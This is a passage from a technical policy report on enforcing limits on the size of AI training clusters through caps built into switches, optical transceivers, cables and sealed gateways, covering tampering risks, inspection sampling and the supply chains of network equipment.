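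This is still useful for a cluster-size limit because the mirror settings form a complete list of which blocks the device connects to each other. For a limit of 128 chips, a verifier could sign settings that join the blocks in pairs and connect them to nothing else. Prompts and answers would enter and leave each pair over the servers' ordinary network, which would need a separate cap. The verifier would not need to check the direct cables inside each block against the limit, as long as none of them left the block.

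The settings would need protection even against brief changes. According to *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026), the mirrors move within milliseconds, but the whole change can take a few seconds because the transceivers and adapters have to restart. The low-communication training in Scher and Thiergart's example exchanges data only every ten minutes, so an owner could join two pods for a few seconds, send the updates and restore the approved settings. Occasional inspections would miss this. The switch would need signed settings that the owner could not change, or a sealed log of every mirror movement.

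Optical switching may also reduce an owner's need for packet switches. *ACOS* (2026) presents a design for a 16-accelerator cluster that uses small optical switches already on sale. These switches cost $125.50 per accelerator, less than one 800 Gb/s transceiver. *RADICAL* (2026) demonstrates a more advanced type with commercial GPU servers and real training workloads. In principle, its 16-port switches could join 256 chips in a two-dimensional network and 4,096 in a three-dimensional one, because each chip would connect to a different switch in each dimension. The demonstration was far smaller than 4,096 chips, but the projection suggests that controlling only high-capacity packet switches would leave other ways to build a large cluster.

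### Switches inside the scale-up network

The fastest links between accelerators have their own switches. In Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks, trays of NVSwitch chips forward the NVLink traffic, and AMD's Helios racks have similar trays. A limit in the scale-out switches does not affect this traffic, so a scale-up group larger than the permitted pod needs a limit in its own switches or in the accelerators.

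The simplest scale-up limit is a physical one, in which every port on the scale-up switches leads to an accelerator in the same rack. The group then cannot grow beyond that rack, and inspectors need only check that no scale-up cable leaves it. In a larger system, the switches would have to enforce a signed division into groups. Huawei's CloudMatrix, with 384 processors, would need at least three groups of 128. AMD's vPods already divide a rack into groups, but the customer controls the division through software.

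Every scale-up switch would have to enforce the same division. Each accelerator in a Helios rack has 18 connections spread across separate switch trays, and the system automatically reroutes traffic through other trays when one path fails. Judging by the rack's total capacity, each connection carries at least 100 GB/s in each direction. A single tray with altered firmware could therefore give the accelerators attached to it enough bandwidth for joint training.

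Broadcom sells Tomahawk 6 for both scale-up and scale-out networks, so one signed firmware design might eventually serve both. The chip could also make scale-up groups of 512 common, which would make a limit in scale-up switches essential.

For racks like Helios, a verifier could avoid much of this work by setting the pod size at one rack. The rack's 72 accelerators have 31 TB of memory, enough for about 38 copies of Llama 3.1 405B, so inference on most models would not need fast links to another rack. The example site would have 228 pods instead of 128, and each would need a capped exit. But the owner could remove the fast scale-out network, and any high-speed cable between two racks would be evidence of a violation.

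## Limits built into optical transceivers and cables

Every optical link has a transceiver at each end, so a limit built into transceivers could also cover cables that run directly between servers and bypass capped switches. But an ordinary transceiver passes on bits without reading them. Nobody appears to have published a design for a cluster-size limit in transceivers. The closest idea is the approved slow cables that Scher and Thiergart briefly mention.

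### Inside a pluggable module

Radha Nagarajan, an executive at Marvell, told the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 that the main parts of an 800 Gb/s or 1.6 Tb/s module are a laser, a silicon photonics chip, a driver, a transimpedance amplifier and a digital signal processor (*AI 下一戰轉向光互連 邁威爾：NPO 2027至2028年進市場*). The module's host (the switch or adapter that holds it) sends it electrical signals over several parallel lanes. The signal processor cleans up the signals, and the driver makes them strong enough to control the photonics chip, which varies the laser's light to represent the bits. At the far end of the fibre, a detector turns the light into a weak current. The amplifier converts the current to a voltage, and the signal processor there recovers the bits.

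None of these steps uses an address. The module treats gradients, prompts and the filler on an idle link in the same way.

Each module also has a small controller, which the host manages through the Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS). The specification comes from OIF, an industry body of network operators and equipment makers. According to OIF's *CMIS* (2025), the host reads and writes the module's memory over two wires. The host can read the vendor's name, part number and serial number, choose among the speeds the module offers, and install new firmware. It can also read the temperature and voltage, and receive an alarm if the incoming signal disappears. Switches from Extreme Networks also display the optical power sent and received.

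A sudden change in received power might show that someone had disturbed a fibre. But the readings pass through the host, which the owner controls, and they don't identify the accelerators using the link.

### Checking a module's identity

Some switches already check a module's identity against a list of approved products, and warn the operator or disable the port if the module isn't listed. Independent sellers get around these checks by writing the expected codes into their own modules. A verifier would need a stronger check, such as requiring each module to prove its identity with a secret key, as the chips in a fixed set do.

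Standards for this are at an early stage. In February, OIF (2026) started a project called Security for CMIS, which will define how hosts and modules authenticate each other and protect their messages. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists several adapters, a DPU and a scale-up switch chip that support attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity and software. The list includes no optical modules.

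### What a module could enforce

A module could have a fixed top speed. Under CMIS the host chooses the speed, so the limit would have to be in the module's hardware or signed firmware. The switch port would have to run slowly too, because an ordinary module has nowhere to store waiting packets. The slowest Ethernet speed in common use is 10 Mb/s, ten times Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 Mb/s, so a module limited to that cap would need a non-standard connection to its host.

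A slow module at a pod's exit also does not restrict the fast modules that the pod needs inside. The owner could use two of those fast modules to make a second exit. At 400 Gb/s, that link would have about 3,800 times the bandwidth that low-communication training needs.

Turning a fast module on only for short periods would not make a good cap either. To average 1 Mb/s, a 400 Gb/s module could transmit for only about 0.2 seconds a day. That is enough time to send a full 8.12 GB training update, but users could not wait up to a day for answers.

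Pairing would make the fast modules harder to misuse. The manufacturer could give two modules matching credentials, and each would carry data only after authenticating the other over the fibre. An active optical cable, which has a transceiver permanently attached to each end of a fibre, is already a physical pair. However, a pair cannot detect where its ends are, so the owner could unplug one end from a switch in the first pod and plug it into one in the second pod, and the link would work normally.

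To prevent this, each module would also have to check the identity and pod number of its host. The host would then need a protected key and a pod number that the owner could not change. A host with those features could enforce pod membership itself, so the module would add a second check but would not replace trusted switches or adapters.

Some future modules may be able to do more. OIF (2026) has started work on a common way for 1.6 Tb/s modules to use MACsec, a standard for encrypting and authenticating Ethernet traffic on a single link. Modules with MACsec could accept traffic only from their partner. They would also have to find the beginning and end of each packet, so a manufacturer could in principle make them count bytes and drop traffic above a limit. OIF's project, however, covers only encryption. IEEE ComSoc's *OIF Launches 7 New Projects Targeting 448G Electrical Interfaces* (2026)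 reports that in November OIF began separate work on managing MACsec in pluggable modules, but it gives no completion date.

A module could also be designed to stop carrying fast traffic after a set period unless the verifier signed a renewal. It would need a protected clock or a counter of its hours in use. If the owner expelled the inspectors, the fast links would eventually stop working, whereas a simple speed limit would leave them running. A state might refuse such modules because a political dispute or a late renewal could shut down its whole cluster.

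Short permissions could also let a pod load a model, which takes about 16 seconds at 400 Gb/s. But an hour-long permission would let the pod complete about six of the exchanges in Scher and Thiergart's low-communication example.

### 98,304 modules

The example site's three-tier network has 49,152 links. If every link is optical and has one module at each end, the site needs 98,304 modules.

Other layouts need fewer, partly because a 1.6 Tb/s port can act as four 400 Gb/s ports (Network World, *The race to 1.6T*). The figures below cover only the network that connects the accelerators.

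| Layout for 16,384 accelerators | Separate modules |
|---|---|
| Three tiers, every link optical | 98,304 |
| Three tiers, copper between servers and leaf switches | 65,536 |
| Two tiers, each 1.6 Tb/s switch module serving four 400 Gb/s links | 28,672 |
| Three tiers, optics built into every switch | 16,384 |

Modules are cheap compared with accelerators. *Inside the coherent pluggable flywheel* (RCR Wireless, 2026) cites figures from the analyst firm Cignal AI showing that 10 million modules of 400 Gb/s or more sold in one quarter for over $5 billion. That is a little over $500 each, so the site's 98,304 modules would cost about $50 million, or $3,000 per accelerator. Every $10 of security hardware added to each module would cost the site about $1 million. At the same rate of sales, manufacturers worldwide ship more modules in a day than the site needs.

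Frequent replacements would complicate any scheme based on paired modules. Assuming, for illustration, that 1% of the modules failed each year, staff would replace about 980 a year, or 19 a week. If the pairs were permanent, staff would also have to discard each failed module's partner, doubling the number thrown away. If staff could create new pairs on site, the verifier would have to protect that process, because someone could also use it to authorise a link between two pods.

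An inspector could obtain a list of serial numbers from the switches within minutes, but the owner's software would produce the list. Checking 98,304 modules with the inspector's own reader, at 30 seconds each, would take about 820 hours, or two weeks for a team of ten. Unplugging the modules would also interrupt the owner's work.

Random sampling would help detect a large violation. Suppose the owner joined all 128 pods in a ring using 128 links, with an altered module at each end. A random sample of about 1,140 modules would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 256 altered modules, assuming that inspectors could recognise it. But if the owner altered only two modules to join two pods, inspectors would have to check about 76,000 modules for the same chance. Tracing the cables that leave each pod would work better for finding a single illicit link.

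### Copper links

Copper cables do not need optical transceivers, so a limit in the transceivers would not affect them. Operators use copper mainly for short links, such as those within a rack. A passive copper cable consists of wires, connectors and usually a small memory chip. SNIA's *SFF-8636 Specification for Management Interface for 4-lane Modules and Cables* (2026) gives cables the same kind of management interface as transceivers. A passive cable can therefore report an identity, but it has no processor that could slow or stop the data.

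Active electrical cables have chips in their connectors that restore the signal, and these chips could enforce a top speed or a pairing much as an optical module could. Broadcom (2026) and the cable maker Molex scheduled a talk at this year's Open Compute Project summit on 224 Gb/s-per-lane versions of these cables with longer reach and better telemetry.

The maximum length of passive copper cables shrinks as speeds rise. OIF (2026) planned a September demonstration of how to extend AI networks beyond 1 metre of passive connectivity at 448 Gb/s per lane. A verifier might therefore ask the owner to put several metres between pods, so that any fast link between them would need optical modules or active cables.

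Limits built into transceivers and cables would not stop low-communication training, because an evader can use slower links that reach farther. Twisted-pair Ethernet carries 1 Gb/s over 100 metres, which is ample for a pod. Inspectors would have to look for ordinary office cables as well as the equipment sold for AI clusters.

### Optics inside the switch package

Co-packaged optics put the light-producing and light-detecting parts in the same package as the switch chip. The electrical signal then travels a much shorter distance, which saves power. Broadcom's Bailly switch uses up to 70% less power than conventional pluggable modules, according to *TrendForce：英伟达、博通CPO交换机展开小量出货*, 许's account of a report by the analyst firm TrendForce. Meta and other large operators have completed trial deployments.

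The technology moved into commercial use in 2026 but is not yet common. Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production* reports TrendForce's finding that Nvidia had begun shipping its new co-packaged switch to selected partners and that Broadcom was making limited shipments of Bailly. Broadcom's newer version, TH6-Davisson, is its third generation. Lambda, a cloud company, announced what it calls the first large-scale deployment, in which Nvidia's photonic switches connect more than 10,000 accelerators in Quebec. This is a company's claim about its own product, but it suggests that a site like the example could already use the technology.

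With optics built into every switch, only the server ends of links have separate modules, so the number of modules falls from 98,304 to 16,384. A pairing rule would then need the switch maker's cooperation, because the module at a server would have to authenticate an optical part inside the switch.

Co-packaged optics would make transceiver limits much less useful but could strengthen limits in the switch. If the optical parts are soldered into the package, an owner cannot easily replace them, and inspectors have one device to examine instead of dozens. That advantage may be weaker if the parts fit into sockets, as they do under Open CPX, an industry agreement launched in March (CableLabs 2026). Another agreement, XPO, covers a dense pluggable module of up to 12.8 Tb/s, enough for 32 links of 400 Gb/s. Separate modules may therefore remain in use alongside co-packaged designs for years.

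Many co-packaged switches keep the laser in a removable unit, which makes it easier to cool and replace. CMIS also covers these units. A laser unit could require renewed permission before producing light, but this would be a crude control. The unit supplies a steady beam before any data is added, so it cannot measure traffic, and switching it off may disable several ports at once.

Near-package optics, which sit on the circuit board beside the chip, may spread sooner than fully co-packaged designs. Nagarajan expects them to reach the market in 2027 or 2028. OIF has started work on a standard for 6.4 and 12.8 Tb/s near-package modules for use in both accelerators and switches. In accelerators, such optics could carry scale-up traffic between racks without a pluggable module, so the limit would have to be built into the accelerator or its optical parts.

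### Approved slow cables

Scher and Thiergart refer to approved low-bandwidth cables and say the verifier should monitor the cables' supply chain so that nobody can alter them to carry more data. They do not describe how such a cable would work. An ordinary fibre or copper cable has no fixed top speed, because its capacity depends partly on the equipment at the ends.

One possible design is a copper cable with a sealed electrical filter that blocks high frequencies. Claude Shannon's formula gives the most data that a noisy channel can carry:

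maximum bits per second = bandwidth in hertz × log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio)

If the filter passes 100,000 hertz and the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise, the maximum data rate is about 1 Mb/s. An owner with better equipment could raise the signal-to-noise ratio to a million, but that would only double the maximum to 2 Mb/s. Real filters let some higher frequencies through, so the design would need a safety margin. Each direction would need its own filtered pair of wires.

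The filter would contain no firmware or keys. Inspectors from both sides could measure it with ordinary laboratory instruments, and the owner could use any converters to connect it to the network. The example site would need 128 such cables, one for each pod. Loading a model would still need a separate, supervised fast path.

For the pod's permitted exit, a cable with a built-in limit seems more promising than limits in tens of thousands of optical modules. But nobody appears to have built such a cable for this purpose, and it would work only if no other cable left the pod.

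### Sealed routes and counted fibres

To rule out other cables, inspectors could enclose each pod, bring its permitted cables out through one opening, and seal the conduits they run through. Cameras could watch the opening. No published proposal sets out this procedure for a cluster-size limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a secure gateway that also depends on physical monitoring to ensure that all traffic passes through it, but leaves that monitoring out of scope.

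Counting cables can understate capacity because one jacket can hold many fibres, and counting fibres can understate it too. Links often use a separate fibre for each direction, but OIF is standardising a bidirectional link that needs only one. It also planned to include multi-core fibre, which has several light paths in a single strand, in its September showcase. The safest rule would be to treat any unapproved fibre as a violation, whatever its apparent capacity.

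A single fibre that inspectors missed could join pods in different buildings or cities, so keeping pods far apart offers little protection. Network World reports that 1.6 Tb/s modules already on sale reach about 2 kilometres, and coherent modules, which use a more complex form of signalling, reach 80 to 120 kilometres.

Approved fibres could also carry hidden signals. Cankaya and colleagues point out that an evader could encode extra data in the phase or polarisation of the light, which an observer who measured only its brightness would miss. The capped device should therefore end the incoming fibre and retransmit the data as new light, which removes these signals. Seals on the fibre can help protect a cap, but the device is still needed because sealed fibre cannot remove hidden signals.

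## How each device could be tampered with or replaced

An owner who wants to defeat a cap can alter the capped device, replace it with an unrestricted one, or route traffic around it. The owner of the example site is a state that wants to cheat in secret, and Petrie and Aarne think such an effort could involve hundreds of specialists. They also warn that a state that helps design or make the devices could build in subtle flaws.

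| Place of the cap | Altering the device | Replacing the device | Routing around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Hard, and may ruin a valuable chip | Needs another, uncapped accelerator | Hard if the cap covers every port |
| Adapter | Needs a flaw or a copied key | Easy | Scale-up links and other ports |
| Switch | Needs a flaw, a copied key or control of the settings | Easy | Direct cables and parallel networks |
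| Optical transceiver | Needs a flaw or a copied key | Very easy | Copper cables |
| One gateway per pod | Depends on its enclosure | Easy unless sealed in place | Any other cable, or a radio |

### Secure boot, device keys and attestation

Secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware when the device powers on. This stops an owner from removing a cap by editing the firmware, because any edit invalidates the signature. The device keeps the public key for this check in memory that nobody can rewrite.

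The signed firmware may still contain a mistake that lets an attacker take control after start-up. Someone could also steal the manufacturer's signing key and use it to approve uncapped firmware. An attacker with physical access to the device may be able to disturb its power supply so that the signature check wrongly succeeds. Petrie and Aarne describe this as the most common physical attack on secure boot, and note that designers can defend against it by repeating important steps and checking for inconsistencies. A firmware flaw is probably more useful to a state than a physical attack, since the same exploit would work on every device of that model.

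The verifier cannot watch each device start, so it relies on attestation, in which the device signs a fingerprint of its loaded firmware with its secret key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed the fingerprint, but not where the device is, which cables are attached to it, or whether the pod's traffic passes through it.

If the owner extracts a device's key, attestation becomes worthless for that device. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an adversary could use a copied key to report false information. A copied key could also admit an uncapped machine to a pod. If the owner copied one adapter's key from each of two pods into the same machine, the unaltered adapters in both pods would treat it as a member and send to it at full speed, so it could pass updates between the pods. At the example site, 128 copied keys could join all the pods. A verifier might notice the same key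 in use in two places, but not if the owner had switched off the original device.

A physically unclonable function makes the key harder to extract. This circuit derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences each time the device needs it, so the device never has to store it. The key still passes through the chip's wiring during use, and Petrie and Aarne say laboratory equipment might be able to read it there.

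### Protections in current products, and recent failures

Nvidia's H100 has secure boot, keys fused into the chip at manufacture, and attestation. Ansari, citing RAND, explains that Nvidia designed these features for clouds that serve many customers and that they do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack. Some of Nvidia's adapters, DPUs and switches also have secure boot or attestation, but neither feature stops an owner from changing the settings of correctly signed firmware.

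Researchers defeated several related protections in 2025:

- Google researchers found that a weak signature check let them load their own microcode, a processor's lowest-level instructions, into AMD chips.
- The Battering RAM attack used a $50 circuit board between a processor and its memory to defeat protections in Intel and AMD server chips.
- The TEE.fail attack used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel servers, and its authors showed that such keys could undermine Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs.

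The last of these is the most worrying for a cluster-size limit. A protected environment on the server's main processor checks an H100's attestation reports, so a failure there can undermine trust in the accelerator too. Both memory attacks need physical access, which a prover always has. Ansari notes that makers of such systems generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope, so the failures are good evidence against relying on today's products to restrain their owners, but they don't show that strong attestation is impossible.

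### Why network devices are easier to replace

A network adapter or switch only carries data, so its owner can replace a capped one with an ordinary one without losing computing power. Removing a restriction from an accelerator is riskier because it could destroy the chip that does the cheater's calculations, and an uncapped replacement would be another scarce accelerator.

Replacement also avoids most of the protections described above. If the owner moves a capped adapter to a spare server, the adapter's secure boot still works and its case is still intact. It could also keep answering the verifier's attestation requests. Inspectors would therefore have to seal the adapter into its server and check the connection as well as the device.

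The accelerator's advantage is smaller for a cluster-size limit than for a limit on how much each chip may calculate. The owner would have to alter thousands of chips to evade a limit on calculation, but only one chip in each pod to join pods together. If half of all attempts destroyed the chip, the owner of the example site would lose about 128 chips to get the 128 it needed. Inspectors would ask about the missing chips, but an owner could plausibly blame some losses on ordinary failures.

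The difference is greater if a state openly leaves the agreement. It could replace 128 gateways within days. If the cap were inside the accelerators, the state would have to find a flaw it could exploit across the fleet or modify chips one by one. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state assigning thousands of technical experts to find such a flaw, so even this cap might only delay the state.

### Making the accelerator depend on its adapter

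A designer could make replacement harder by having the accelerator work only with an approved adapter. O'Gara and colleagues describe a general version called component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and refuse to work in unfamiliar combinations. They mention it as a defence against disassembly and reassembly, citing reports from 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. Nobody appears to have published a version for cluster-size limits, but it could work like this:

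1. At start-up, the accelerator asks the adapter for an attestation.
2. The accelerator checks the answer against a list of approved adapters and firmware.
3. The two devices agree on an encryption key, and the accelerator encrypts everything it sends so that only this adapter can read it.
4. They repeat the check regularly.

Without the encryption, the signature would show only that an approved adapter was reachable. The owner could leave one connected to answer the checks while sending data through an ordinary adapter.

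Encryption should not reduce speed much. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's PCIe traffic would take about 0.5% of its computing power. They guess that owners would tolerate a total overhead of 1–2% in typical cases and 5% where regulation required it.

The host server is a harder problem because it normally has access to the accelerator's memory, so it could copy out the updates and send them through another port. The accelerator would have to deny the host this access, or the host would need attested software of its own. Nvidia's confidential computing already restricts the host, but the version that Petrie and Aarne examined in 2025 also blocked direct memory access by other companies' devices. Adapters rely on that access for speed, so Nvidia might have to change the feature. The check would also have to run on every accelerator, because a single chip without it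 could collect the whole pod's updates over NVLink and send them out.

If the two devices are bound together, a firmware update could probably add the check to existing accelerators, so there would be no need to wait years for new chips. But each accelerator maker would have to write and sign its own update, which is unnecessary if a separate adapter enforces the cap alone. The cap would again depend on the accelerator's own security, which its maker did not design to resist the owner.

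In return, a cheater could no longer bypass the cap with an ordinary adapter, and would have to extract an approved adapter's key or defeat the accelerator's firmware. If each accelerator accepted only one named adapter, a stolen key would work for only one accelerator, but the verifier would have to approve every repair.

A physical link would require no changes to the chip or its firmware. Inspectors could seal the adapter and its accelerators inside one tamper-evident tray, so nobody could swap the adapter without breaking the seal. Repairs would then have to be supervised. Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used about as many accelerators as the example site, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or nearly nine a day. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Not every interruption requires a new part, but inspectors could easily have trays to reseal every day.

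### Finding traffic that goes another way

Even a device that works perfectly cannot limit traffic that bypasses it. Scher and Thiergart propose random inspections and cameras. Inspectors would also need a record of what should cross each pod's sealed boundary: one data cable, the power supply and the cooling pipes. On later visits, they would count the cables again and compare the seals with earlier photographs.

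Seals and cameras offer less protection when a cheater needs to tamper in only a few places. Petrie and Aarne note that some seals from the Cold War can apparently be defeated, but think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without detection. Connecting two pods with a single hidden fibre, however, might require breaking only two seals. Overlapping measures would help, such as a camera that watches each seal and sends signed images directly to the verifier. Data centres usually have cameras already, but the owner controls the recordings.

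Staff could also carry updates by hand. An ordinary memory stick can hold the 8.12 GB update from Scher and Thiergart's low-communication example. With 500 training steps between exchanges, staff would have almost an hour for each trip. Inspectors would have to control storage devices as well as cables at the pod's boundary.

Limiting radio links between pods requires shielding, and Shannon's formula gives a rough idea of how much. A channel 100 MHz wide, with a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, can carry at most about 1 Gb/s. To hold that channel to 1 Mb/s, the metal enclosures around the pods would have to weaken the signal by a factor of about 140,000. Commercial shielded rooms commonly weaken signals by a factor of a million or more, so this seems achievable, though a stronger transmitter or a wider channel would require more shielding.

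The shield's openings are probably harder to secure than its walls. Petrie and Aarne give a figure of 1,200 W for Nvidia's B200, so a pod of 128 would release more than 150 kW of heat. The shield has to let that heat out while blocking radio signals. The power cables need filters too, because ordinary electrical wiring can carry network traffic, as it already does with household adapters.

### Tamper evidence and the timing of inspections

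Ansari's case for tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof hardware rests on what each of his three kinds of adversary can do:

- Commercial companies mostly look for weaknesses in firmware or licensing rules. Signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can in principle stop them.
- Well-resourced groups that are not states can attack selected devices physically, for example by measuring power use to learn a key.
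- States can use semiconductor laboratories to probe and edit individual chips, or insert a flaw during manufacture that affects a whole production run.

For companies and non-state groups, the hardware only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. For states, it should leave evidence of tampering that inspectors can find later. Ansari thinks laboratory attacks on thousands of individual chips are economically implausible even for a state. This argument is good for limits on each chip's calculation but weaker for limits on cluster size, because the owner of the example site would need to alter only 128 devices. The case for tamper evidence on cluster-size limits therefore depends more on how often inspectors check the devices.

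Suppose each pod has one gateway, and inspectors examine one randomly chosen gateway a week. If the owner altered all 128 gateways and trained for 54 days, each of the seven or eight checks in that time would find an altered one. If the owner altered only 16 gateways to join 16 pods, each check would have a one-in-eight chance of finding one. The same training run would take eight times as long, though, and the owner would have about a one-in-4,000 chance of escaping detection in all of the roughly 62 checks. A smaller violation therefore doesn't help the owner much, because the extra time roughly cancels the lower chance of detection at each check.

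This calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise an altered gateway, and that the owner cannot restore the original after the inspectors arrive. It also assumes a run as large as Llama 3's. A shorter run would face fewer checks, so the inspection rate has to be set for the smallest run the agreement is meant to catch.

### Many devices or a few gateways

If every adapter enforced the cap and the owner altered one per pod, checking an adapter at random would have only a 1 in 128 chance of finding an altered one, even if every pod took part. Inspectors would have to examine 128 adapters a week to match one weekly check of a gateway. A small team could do this, but each examination might interrupt a working server.

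Each additional device also adds firmware that must be trusted. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* includes accelerators, adapters, DPUs, switches and their firmware among the parts a cluster's security depends on. It warns that an attack on the management systems can spread across a whole cluster. An owner who controls those systems might be able to change thousands of capped adapters at once.

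A few gateways can each have much stronger protection. Adding $10 of security hardware to every optical module in the example site's original network would cost as much as spending nearly $7,700 on each of 128 gateways. A gateway that handles 1 Mb/s would produce little heat, so it could use a sealed enclosure like those that already protect small cryptographic computers. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four such devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

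Because gateways are cheap, inspectors could also replace a few at random each month and cut the old ones open in a laboratory. Doing the same with accelerators would destroy expensive chips.

The main danger of using a few identical gateways is that one design flaw would affect them all. The two sides could reduce this risk by each building its own limiter and connecting them in series. Traffic could then go no faster than the slower limiter allowed, and the owner would have to defeat two independent designs. However, either side's limiter could cut off the pod, by accident or as sabotage.

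*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, takes a related approach to network taps and the environment in which a verifier checks their records. Both sides have to trust only analog components that they can inspect, while everything digital relies on repeated calculation and cross-checks. An approved slow cable with a sealed filter would suit this approach because it has no firmware or keys. Placed after the two limiters, it could keep the rate low even if both failed.

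### Simple components that engineers can check formally

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites to protect trained models from the most advanced state attackers. Each site would be divided into strictly separated parts and use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Components would preferably have only the features they need. Engineers would use formal methods to check mathematically that the designs of the most important components meet their specifications.

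A gateway for a cluster-size limit would be a good candidate for this treatment because its central function is a token bucket, which needs little more than a counter, a clock, a comparison and a queue. A token bucket is far easier to check than the firmware of a modern DPU.

Operators could also load a model into the pod through a fast inward diode without giving updates a fast way out. The sender would need a protocol that works without acknowledgements, such as one that adds redundant data so the receiver can repair errors. Inspectors would still have to control what enters, because an uncapped machine outside the pod could otherwise send updates in through the diode.

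RAND says such sites can be built today with proven technologies, but that their limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Capped gateways would be less restrictive because the owner could still change the software inside each pod.

RAND also assumes that the owner wants the protections to work. Formal methods can show that a gateway's design obeys the cap, but not that the owner has installed that design. Inspectors would still have to compare the installed gateways with the approved design and look for cables that bypass them.

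## Who makes the equipment and what controlling it would take

Governments could try to stop owners from obtaining uncapped network equipment, much as the United States restricts sales of accelerators to China. Such controls work best when only a few companies make a product and buyers have no substitute. The fastest switches come fairly close to meeting both conditions. But low-communication training needs only slower equipment, which is cheap, common and made by companies in many countries.

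### Designers, foundries and assemblers

Several companies contribute to one switch. A company such as Broadcom designs the chip that forwards packets. A foundry, usually Taiwan's TSMC for the fastest chips, manufactures it. An assembler builds the finished switch, and the cloud company that ordered it may write the operating system. A government that wanted caps in new switches could ask the designer to build the limit into the chip's circuits, the foundry to report how many chips it made and for whom, and the assembler to install the key that the switch uses to check its firmware.

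Four American companies, Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell and Cisco, design most of the fastest switch chips on sale outside China. TSMC manufactures the fastest designs for all four. In fiscal 2025, it produced about 95% of Broadcom's wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into chips, according to Medici List, a website that summarises filings such as Broadcom's *2025 Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2025).

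More companies compete to sell complete switches. IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026) puts sales of Ethernet switches for data centres at $10.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia had 21.5% of the market and the Californian company Arista had 20.7%. Cisco's share works out at about 18%. The rest went to companies such as HPE and Huawei, and to makers of white-box switches, which are unbranded and often follow a cloud company's own design. The rankings change quickly. IDC described this as Nvidia's first time in the lead, although IDC (2025) had already ranked it first in the second quarter of 2025, with 25.9%.

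Switch sales for AI clusters alone are more concentrated. Nvidia and Celestica, a Canadian contract manufacturer, together had half the market for Ethernet switches in these clusters in 2025, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More than Doubles Size of InfiniBand* (2026). Ethernet made up just over two-thirds of switch sales for AI clusters, and InfiniBand, which comes almost entirely from Nvidia, made up most of the rest. If Nvidia and Celestica had equal shares of the Ethernet market, Nvidia accounted for roughly half the value of all switches sold for AI clusters that year. In the second quarter of 2026, Celestica led in Ethernet, followed by Nvidia, Arista and Cisco, according to Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*.

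Celestica and Arista build most of their AI switches around Broadcom chips, so the market is more concentrated than the number of assemblers suggests. Governments could put a cluster-size cap into most new switch chips for AI clusters outside China if only Broadcom and Nvidia cooperated. A cap in the firmware would involve many more companies, because each assembler or cloud company may sign its own firmware.

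Huawei designs its own switch chips and sells complete switches. Converge Digest reported that it was one of the three leading suppliers of Ethernet switches for AI clusters in 2024. According to IDC (2026), its share of all Ethernet switch sales fell from 10.6% in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8% in the following quarter. A drop that large in three months probably reflects the timing of orders more than Huawei's ability to make switches.

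Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD sell adapters for AI clusters, and Nvidia offers its switches, DPUs and cables as one package. Amazon and some other large cloud companies design adapters for their own use. A rule that applied only to companies selling adapters would miss these in-house adapters, so governments would have to regulate the cloud companies too.

Scale-up switches depend more on a single company. Nvidia's NVLink dominates scale-up networks, according to Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-end Switch Sales to Approach $1 Trillion* (2026). Because Nvidia designs both the accelerators and the switches between them, it could enforce a limit in either. Huawei is in the same position with its CloudMatrix systems, as is Google with its TPU systems.

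### Optical modules and lasers

Chinese companies are much stronger in optics. InnoLight and Eoptolink are among the largest makers of optical modules for AI clusters, and their major customers include American cloud companies. Among American companies, Coherent makes both modules and lasers, and Lumentum supplies lasers to other module makers. Marvell and Broadcom supply most of the signal processors inside the modules.

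A high-speed module from a Chinese factory may contain an American signal processor and an American or Japanese laser. The United States could withhold the processors and many of the lasers, while China could withhold the finished modules. Since February 2025, China has also required a licence to export indium phosphide, the semiconductor in many high-speed lasers. Either country could slow the other's construction of new clusters, but it would probably slow its own as well.

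Some laser parts come from very few factories. Broadcom gets certain components, including its indium phosphide wafers, only from its own plants in Fort Collins and Breinigsville, in the United States, according to PolicyRisk, another website that summarises filings. Inspectors could count output at such a plant fairly easily. But other companies make lasers, and inspectors could not tell from a count of lasers which modules joined two pods.

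### Comparison with accelerators

The accelerator supply chain has several successive bottlenecks. Koopmanschap and Barten list TSMC, which fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins an accelerator to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, or halt production as a last resort.

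The fastest switch chips share the TSMC bottleneck, but most need no high-bandwidth memory and so avoid two of the other bottlenecks. Switch chips can also be made with older manufacturing processes. Broadcom's Tomahawk 4, announced in 2019, is a 7-nanometre chip that can serve 64 ports of 400 Gb/s, as many as the switches in Cisco's H100 clusters have. The Chinese foundry SMIC has since made chips of roughly that generation for Huawei's phones. China could therefore probably make switch chips for large clusters without TSMC, though perhaps in smaller numbers and at higher cost.

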